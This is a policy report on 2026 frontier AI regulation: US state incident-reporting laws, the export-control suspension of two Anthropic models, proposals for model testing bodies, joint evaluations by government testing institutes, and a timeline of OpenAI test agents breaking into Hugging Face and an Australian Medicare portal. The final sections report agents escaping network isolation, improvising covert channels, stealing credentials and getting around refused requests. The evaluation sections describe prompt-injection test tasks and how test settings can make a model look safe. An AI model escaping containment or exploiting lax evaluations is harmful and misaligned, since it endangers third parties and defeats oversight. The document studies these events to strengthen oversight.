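- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

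A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

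Under these definitions, if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the first category does not apply and the developer may have nothing to report. The EU's Code of Practice gives a company five days to report the same theft. For other countries, this may be the most serious omission in the American laws, because a thief can run the copy anywhere and a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

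In the earlier hospital example, Kestrel's duty to report would depend largely on what caused the break-in. If Kestrel's agent acted unprompted and a patient was injured, Kestrel would probably have to report a loss of control. If a customer had told the agent to break in, the same injury would probably not be reportable under any of the three laws. The victim's location makes no difference, because the definitions contain no geographical limit. But they exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer would not have to count harm that a lawful American military or intelligence operation caused abroad.

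The state laws rely mainly on publicity because their fines are small and apply only to large developers. Only the state attorney general can seek them, and a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident faces no fine under these clauses. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million to $3 million per violation in the American states.

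Under all three state laws, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, and this provision matters more for a shared standard than the size of the fines. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, though the laws do not require it to adopt any. If several countries agreed on a technical standard and a developer wrote it into its framework, the attorney general of California could enforce that standard without new legislation.

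### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois kept a requirement for outside checks that legislators in two other states had dropped. CSIS records that an early version of New York's RAISE Act included such checks and that legislators removed them after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

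From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy.

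The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own framework. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass, just as one with a high risk tolerance could satisfy the EU's Code. A foreign authority could still use the published report, because it would show whether the developer does what it promises, and someone other than the developer would have signed it.

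### Whether a report can cross the border

No state law clearly requires anyone to tell a foreign authority about an incident. California and Illinois let officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Neither state includes foreign authorities in its list of recipients, and a cautious official would probably treat that list as complete.

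New York's law leaves more room for sharing reports abroad. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office that receives reports may pass them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act's definitions do not explain this phrase or limit it to American bodies, and the office may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies. New York could therefore probably send a report to the AI Office in Brussels or to Ofcom in London.

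The emergency rule is a second opening, and the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring developers to warn a foreign authority. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". If the people in danger were patients in a hospital in Lyon, the French police would seem to qualify. The laws also add "as required by law", which makes this less clear, and a developer in San Francisco would more likely call the FBI.

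SB 53 protects employees who work on critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Illinois has a similar rule. Neither list includes foreign regulators, so an engineer in California who used the AI Office's anonymous channel would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which might not apply.

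For now, foreign authorities will learn most from the documents that developers have to publish, which cover models used in many countries. But developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets or U.S. national security, and those may be the passages a foreign regulator most needs.

### How a federal rule could take over

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated rule, complying with that rule counts as complying with California's, and breaking it counts as a breach of state law. If the federal rule becomes weaker, the office must withdraw the designation.

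Because federal guidance qualifies, the federal government could create a single national reporting rule without waiting for Congress, and California could punish breaches of it. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so the state might stop receiving them. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits.

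None of the three laws offers the same recognition to a foreign rule. A developer that has reported an incident to the AI Office must report it again to California, in a different form and to a different deadline. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. This modest form of mutual recognition would have spared companies duplicate work without lowering the standard much.

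Lawyers disagree on whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they do in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. The laws' definitions and incident-reporting rules better support the first view, but a developer that prepares only for California will not be ready for an Illinois audit.

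The laws can also reach foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that RAISE covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. RAISE would cover a large French or Chinese developer with customers in New York, and New York, as a host authority, would face the usual difficulty of inspecting a company abroad.

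### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The main federal body for frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It tests models before release and works with foreign testing institutes. CSIS lists CAISI agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no statutory power to stop a release.

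In 2026, the administration briefly considered a stronger approach. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of a process in which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order issued on 2 June instead created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access.

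The administration has been firmer with the states. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override current and future state AI laws. Congress had already considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws generally stand unless Congress or the courts intervene. However, California's SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal government might therefore displace parts of SB 53 for a particular company through a contract.

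On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and finance, reports that the Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results. Foreign authorities have no right to see those results, so the audits are of little use to them. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits of the same companies from 2028 and make them at least partly public.

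### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government acted against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after Anthropic released them. TechCentral, a South African technology site, reports that the case began when Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that weaker rival models could do the same.

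On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

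Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick claimed. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim export controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department notify a particular company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

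Both claims were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill to let it control remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Although the second ground concerns particular countries, the letter covered every foreigner. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

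Foreign users learned about the order from Anthropic, which announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that both models were going offline for all customers and that its other models would stay available. Anthropic had received the order by letter at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so Anthropic could tell customers only what it understood the concern to be. A US official later confirmed that the order existed.

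Neither Mayer Brown nor TechCentral mentions any notice to foreign governments. Those governments may have learned of the order from the news, as their citizens did, even though hospitals, banks and ministries in their countries could have been using the models. Read literally, the order also covered the staff of foreign testing institutes, so the governments best placed to check the American concern would have lost access to the models when they needed to test them.

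The order ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, records that the Commerce Department terminated the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic said the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook.

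The government got a worldwide shutdown in June without ordering one, so CSIS's observation that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos needs some qualification. But the shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic could not check nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept using both models with the disputed weakness still in them. An export control protects the United States from what foreigners might do with a model, whereas a safety order would protect people everywhere from the model itself. Other countries need their home authority to be able to issue safety orders, but the power they saw used in June was an export control.

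### Who should be able to stop a model

The shutdown gave the heads of the leading laboratories a strong reason to want clearer rules. Their proposals all give the United States the central role but differ on who would run the tests and whether anyone could block a release.

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, the developers would fund it and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. It would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, wherever the developer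 was based. Hassabis wants the body running before the end of 2026. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea.

He argues that the most capable models need expert testing soon and that a published protocol would be more predictable than a letter on a Friday evening. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He points out that international standards bodies for banking and anti-money-laundering succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties. The compulsory second stage would answer much of this objection, if it were ever introduced. The proposal would also leave the export-control power unchanged, so the government could still act outside the protocol.

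Other countries would get better-tested models from the body Hassabis proposes, but the plan gives them neither a seat on its board nor a right to its results. If they accepted its approval in place of their own tests, they would be recognising a foreign certificate without any peer review behind it. The plan also does not explain how to make Chinese developers take part, and exclusion from the American market would matter little to a company that gives away its model's weights.

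Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued instead, in an essay in June, for a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. After the suspension, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such an agency would give foreign authorities a single American counterpart with the legal power to act, which they lack today. For it to act on harm in Jakarta or Lagos, Congress would have to include foreign victims in the agency's statutory purpose, which it might not do.

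Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times*. For domestic policy, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and require the most capable models to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Large developers would face annual independent audits. The new federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

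OpenAI argues that elected governments should set the rules, but that a new institution must build expertise before taking on more duties. The blueprint also gives other governments the clearest role. Democracies would develop compatible safety frameworks, trusted channels for sharing information and coordinated responses to serious incidents. Common audit standards would let one audit serve several jurisdictions, and the network of national testing institutes could eventually help governments check whether agreed safeguards are in place. That comes close to a shared standard with peer review. Its weakness is that no authority in the home state could stop a release, however bad the test results, and countries outside the democratic group would have no obvious way to join.

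The administration rejects binding limits. According to CSIS, it argues that the United States has to win a race with China, that onerous rules slow innovation, and that differing state laws burden American companies. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. A host state could accept part of this argument, since it may prefer depending on American developers that some government can regulate to depending on models whose weights are already public. But the June order weakens the argument considerably, because it imposed a binding limit without the notice, published criteria or predictable process that a statute could have supplied. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that export control had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company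 that falls out of favour.

Under the administration's approach, other countries would have to rely on the goodwill of American companies and officials, and on their own defences, which some are already strengthening. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank has given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they will defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The ECB can order this without US agreement because it supervises the banks.

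## The network of government AI testing institutes

When several states enforce one standard separately, their tests have to give the same results. If Kestrel's model passes in state A and fails the same requirement in state B, the two states are in practice enforcing different standards. The main attempt to prevent this is a network of ten government bodies that test AI models. Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members include the EU's AI Office and CAISI, the American testing centre.

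### Members, mandate and a new name

The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not a member, so the network includes a testing body from the American developers' home country but not from the Chinese developers'. China also has interest in comparable tests. The World Internet Conference's report, produced largely by Beijing institutions, puts them first among its recommendations for international coordination.

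The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports.

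The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. In the American case the job changed too. The Commerce Department said that CAISI would guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is an odd task for a body whose test methods foreign regulators may want to adopt. (CAISI got yet another name in October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

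In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and builds on a publication by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. It explains how to choose a test's purpose and a suitable set of tasks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and log and debug the runs. The members plan to work on further guidance, especially for AI agents.

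### Three joint tests

The guidance follows three joint exercises, which the members designed mainly to study testing methods.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two in each of two strands, all unnamed |
| Material | School mathematics, reading, and a test in 14 languages | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, in ten languages including English | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
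| Main runs | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

(The languages exercise also had a smaller cybersecurity strand, which the UK led.)

The pilot is the clearest evidence on how much testing institutes' results can differ, because three institutes tested one model on the same questions. In the mathematics test, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, the UK's was 94.8% and the US's was 96.4%. The institutes then exchanged code and logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to differences in how long an answer each institute allowed and how its software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The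 British and American scores still differed by slightly more than their stated margins of error.

The reading test included questions whose answers were not in the text, to see whether the model would make something up. The institutes deliberately used different prompts for this test. The UK gave basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3, while Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US let the model reason first, spent extra time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. None of the institutes had made a mistake this time, so debugging could not reconcile the scores. Before institutes can compare such results, they have to agree how hard a tester should try to get the best performance from a model.

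Safety tests add another difficulty, because someone has to judge whether an answer is acceptable. In the languages exercise, an AI model scored the responses and native speakers then checked them. The AI judge was often unreliable. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against attempts to trick the model was the weakest of the five kinds tested.

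Agents were even harder to score. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. In some, the user asks for something criminal. In others, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The larger of the two models tested passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller passed about 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In a typical dispute, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The human reviewers failed it for partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

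In those pass rates, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to complete certain harmless tasks. A regulator would therefore be wrong to conclude from a 46% pass rate that the model did harm in the other 54% of cases.

### How a model crosses a pass mark

Suppose the shared standard includes a hacking test of 40 tasks and requires a developer to add safeguards before release if its model solves 10 or more. The figures in this table are invented, and the model is the same in every row.

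| How an institute tests Kestrel's model | Tasks solved | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, command line available, one attempt per task | 9 | No extra safeguards |
| Carefully written prompt, command line available, one attempt | 11 | Extra safeguards |
| Carefully written prompt, no command line, one attempt | 8 | No extra safeguards |
| Plain prompt, command line available, one success in five attempts is enough | 14 | Extra safeguards |

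The agents exercise gives some idea of how much test settings affect results. The UK, the AI Office and Australia ran two models on the hacking tasks with a common baseline, then varied the settings. When they added instructions to reason through the problem, one model's average on the easier set of tasks fell from 67.5% to 62.0%. But a statistical analysis of both models and both sets of tasks found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. The agents often worked around the missing tool, for example by running Python through the command line. Seah and colleagues suggest removing tools more thoroughly in future tests.

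The scoring rule may matter more. On 45 of the 79 easier tasks, one of the models succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A rule that counts a task as passed after one success would therefore give that model a higher score than a rule that averages the attempts. Faults in the test can also affect scores. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent was supposed to open, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

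So the choice of settings will often make no difference to the outcome, but it can decide whether a model near the threshold passes. In a test for dangerous capabilities, carelessness also tends to make a model look safe, because it lowers the score and a low score counts as a pass. A home authority that wanted to protect its developer might manage it without falsifying anything, just by using a plain prompt and a short time limit. Anyone who reviews another state's enforcement should therefore ask for the settings and logs as well as the score.

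The institutes have proposed some remedies. The pilot report suggests registering a test's design before running it, and reporting a range of scores across different prompts. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends fixing the scoring criteria in advance and running tests on common software. A shared standard should probably also treat scores close to the threshold as undecided until a second institute has repeated the test.

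### Who is able to repeat a test

Some members may not be able to provide that second opinion. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in each of the three exercises, and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. They found no documented model runs by Kenya or Canada. For the agents exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Canada, a wealthy country, was in a similar position, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role, and they may leave out some work.

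The automated judges in the agents exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice the errors were in a poor position to correct them, because India is not a member of the network and Kenya, which supplied the Kiswahili reviewers, had no control over the judges.

An authority that cannot rerun a test has to trust another institute's result, much as it has to trust Kestrel's own documents. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. This would be worth doing even if it slowed the tests, though computing costs will limit it. Each hacking attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Ten attempts at each of 119 tasks could take almost 3 billion tokens for one model under one setting.

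### What institutes may tell each other

Some institutes also work together in pairs. Australia and Canada have signed a memorandum of understanding to share information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says they will also do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems and support internationally recognised guidelines on evaluation. Such memoranda are normally statements of intent, so neither government could insist on seeing a particular result.

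The UK and the United States agreed in April 2024 to run at least one joint test. Later that year they tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies gave both institutes access for a limited period and saw the findings before releasing the models. NIST describes the work on o1 as "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the Claude results were the first the two institutes had shared from parallel tests of an unreleased model. Because the tests were complementary, they provide less evidence than the pilot about whether two institutes would get the same result.

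Agreements between governments cover only what an institute is free to pass on, which depends first on the developer's terms. A developer that gives access voluntarily can attach conditions to it, and might withhold its next model from an institute that sent unwelcome results to nine other governments. Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial programmes that give outside researchers access to models or computing power publishes its rules on what those researchers may disclose. The terms for governments may be better or worse. The joint exercises largely avoided the problem by using models whose weights were already public, but the languages exercise still does not reveal which model got which score, and the agents exercise does not name its models. That is reasonable for research on methods, but an authority has to know which model a result belongs to before it can take action.

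Secrecy law is another limit. The AI Act's rule on sharing confidential information abroad refers to regulators, so it probably does not cover most of the other institutes in the network.

Classification matters most for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States have long-standing ways to exchange secret material as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but the network's other six members are outside it. Secrecy is also justified for some unclassified material. A paper by the Canadian institute, as summarised by UK AISI, argues for openness about purposes and methods but "selective disclosure" of hazardous material, such as test questions on biological weapons or successful ways past a model's safeguards. Publishing the questions could help an attacker, and developers might train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the test worthless.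 The public repository of results planned under the Paris Call would face the same limits.

Evidence about the most dangerous capabilities is therefore likely to reach the fewest states. Institutes can share methods, code, settings and results on open models much more freely.

### From test method to legal duty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how shared methods could acquire legal force. At first, companies give the government the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies such as the institutes then run their own tests. Eventually regulators use those tests to decide whether a company may release a potentially dangerous model. An international agency, which could grow out of the network, would check that national systems match, and access to the most advanced chips would depend on its approval, much as in Trager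 and colleagues' proposal. Under this plan, the institutes would not need powers of their own, because the regulator that relied on their results would have them.

Parts of this route already exist. The AI Office, which can sanction developers, ran the same hacking tests as the British and Australian institutes, from the same baseline. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that it was one of the three members that ran them. In the United States, the three state laws would require a large developer to follow the network's guidance if it wrote that guidance into its safety framework. Common methods might also make companies more willing to cooperate. In April 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules for evaluation.

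Most institutes cannot compel companies to cooperate, so they test only what companies let them test, for as long as companies allow. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to report safety results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States did not take part in the agents exercise, though the testers used software that CAISI had built. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published since July 2025, and the most capable models have changed a great deal since then.

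The objection is stronger on access than on powers. A national authority can adopt someone else's test method and punish breaches under its own law. But it cannot test an unreleased model unless its law obliges the developer to provide access and the developer cares enough about that market to obey. The EU may be able to insist on access, but Kenya almost certainly can't, so for most host states the network's methods will be useful mainly for checking models after release.

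Agreement on methods would also leave open how much dangerous capability is too much. None of the four parts of the guidance that UK AISI describes addresses that question, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves it to each developer. Two states could adopt the guidance in full, measure the same capability in the same model and still reach opposite decisions about its release. Governments will have to negotiate a threshold themselves, because better measurement does not determine how much risk to accept.

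Giving the tests legal force would also change the institutes' work. In the pilot, Singapore's score changed by 6.3 points after colleagues in two other countries reviewed its code, and the mistake did no harm. If a fine had depended on the first score, the developer would have had good grounds for an appeal, and the institute would have had a reason not to share its code. A law that relies on these tests could require a second institute to repeat them before any sanction. The institutes would need no new powers, but the developer would have to give both of them access.

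## The 2026 agent break-ins: who was told, and when

Tests of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended either break-in.

Both cases left detailed records of who told whom. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and an Australian senator obtained almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages about the website. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew what its agent had done, but the victim had noticed nothing.

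### Hugging Face: the victim knew first

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models with a test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and it had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got online on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

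Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

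OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July.) The two companies were now discussing the attack, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

Linking the attack to OpenAI took another three days. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

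OpenAI had missed at least three earlier signs. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal software store, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI reported the flaw the next day to JFrog, which makes the store's software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were online again.

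OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Seen from outside, all three were near misses, and neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act requires companies to report near misses. If OpenAI had warned other companies in early July that its agents could escape, and named the server they escaped through, Hugging Face might have identified the intruder within hours of finding it.

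The report's account of OpenAI's initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the affected companies, but no public authority. OpenAI may have told officials without disclosing it. The only notice to a government on record came from Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents they were.

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its report, the independent research firms METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the three early signs or the discovery on 19 and 20 July. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had hired, validated key findings. Still, the independent reviewers could examine the agents' behaviour much more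 closely than OpenAI's response, and the evidence for when OpenAI noticed what was happening comes largely from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal: the developer knew first

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, run by the agency Services Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal files, though OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

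Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it after the Hugging Face attack, when the company began searching records of past tests and training runs for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on the government's emails and texts, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. They did not discuss the break-in, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays *Guardian Australia*. Altman may not have known about it, though that could point to a problem with how OpenAI reported incidents internally.

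The news then took two weeks to get from an inbox to the public. All times here are Australian.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and rate its impact "low"; they tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26pm and take the portal offline at 6pm |
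| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI institute hear of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The email's wording may have slowed the response. It first described a "security vulnerability" in the Medicare service, then explained that an OpenAI model had used it. Services Australia treated the email much like any report of a software flaw, checking whether the flaw was real and fixing it. That was a sensible way to secure the portal, but as a result the government's AI specialists heard late. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether anyone had involved the AI institute, the agency's security chief said nobody had. The institute belongs to the international testing network, so it was probably the Australian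 body best placed to ask its foreign counterparts whether they had seen anything similar.

The government also had reasons to keep the incident quiet. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff saw news that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and asked whether it was about to publish this one too. The security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the government's consent. Keeping the incident secret protected the portal while it was still online. That reason was weaker after 15 September, when the portal was offline, though officials were still working out what else the agents had touched.

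When Albanese did speak, part of the government's account was too reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described the agents' contact with three other public bodies, including Victoria's health department, as apparently "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics. It then disclosed another incident, at a wildfire database in New South Wales, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. Australia evidently relied on OpenAI for much of what it knew about the intrusions.

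### Where the time went

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in starts | 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Total delay before OpenAI tells the victim | 9 days | 83 days |
| The public hears of the break-in | 16 July, from the victim | 24 September, from the prime minister |
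| First independent report or public hearing | 26 August, after 46 days | 6 October, after 109 days |

(Tom's Hardware counts roughly ten days for Hugging Face. The usual dates for Medicare, 18 June and 10 September, come from different time zones.)

News of the Medicare break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for up to 54 days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. The news took the last 9 days to pass through the government to the prime minister's office.

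A reporting deadline can shorten only the middle stage. The first stage depends on how closely developers watch their agents. Australia could shorten the last stage on its own, with a staffed contact point and a rule about whom to call. The report sat unread in the tip-off inbox for a day and a half, which is longer than an entire 24-hour reporting deadline.

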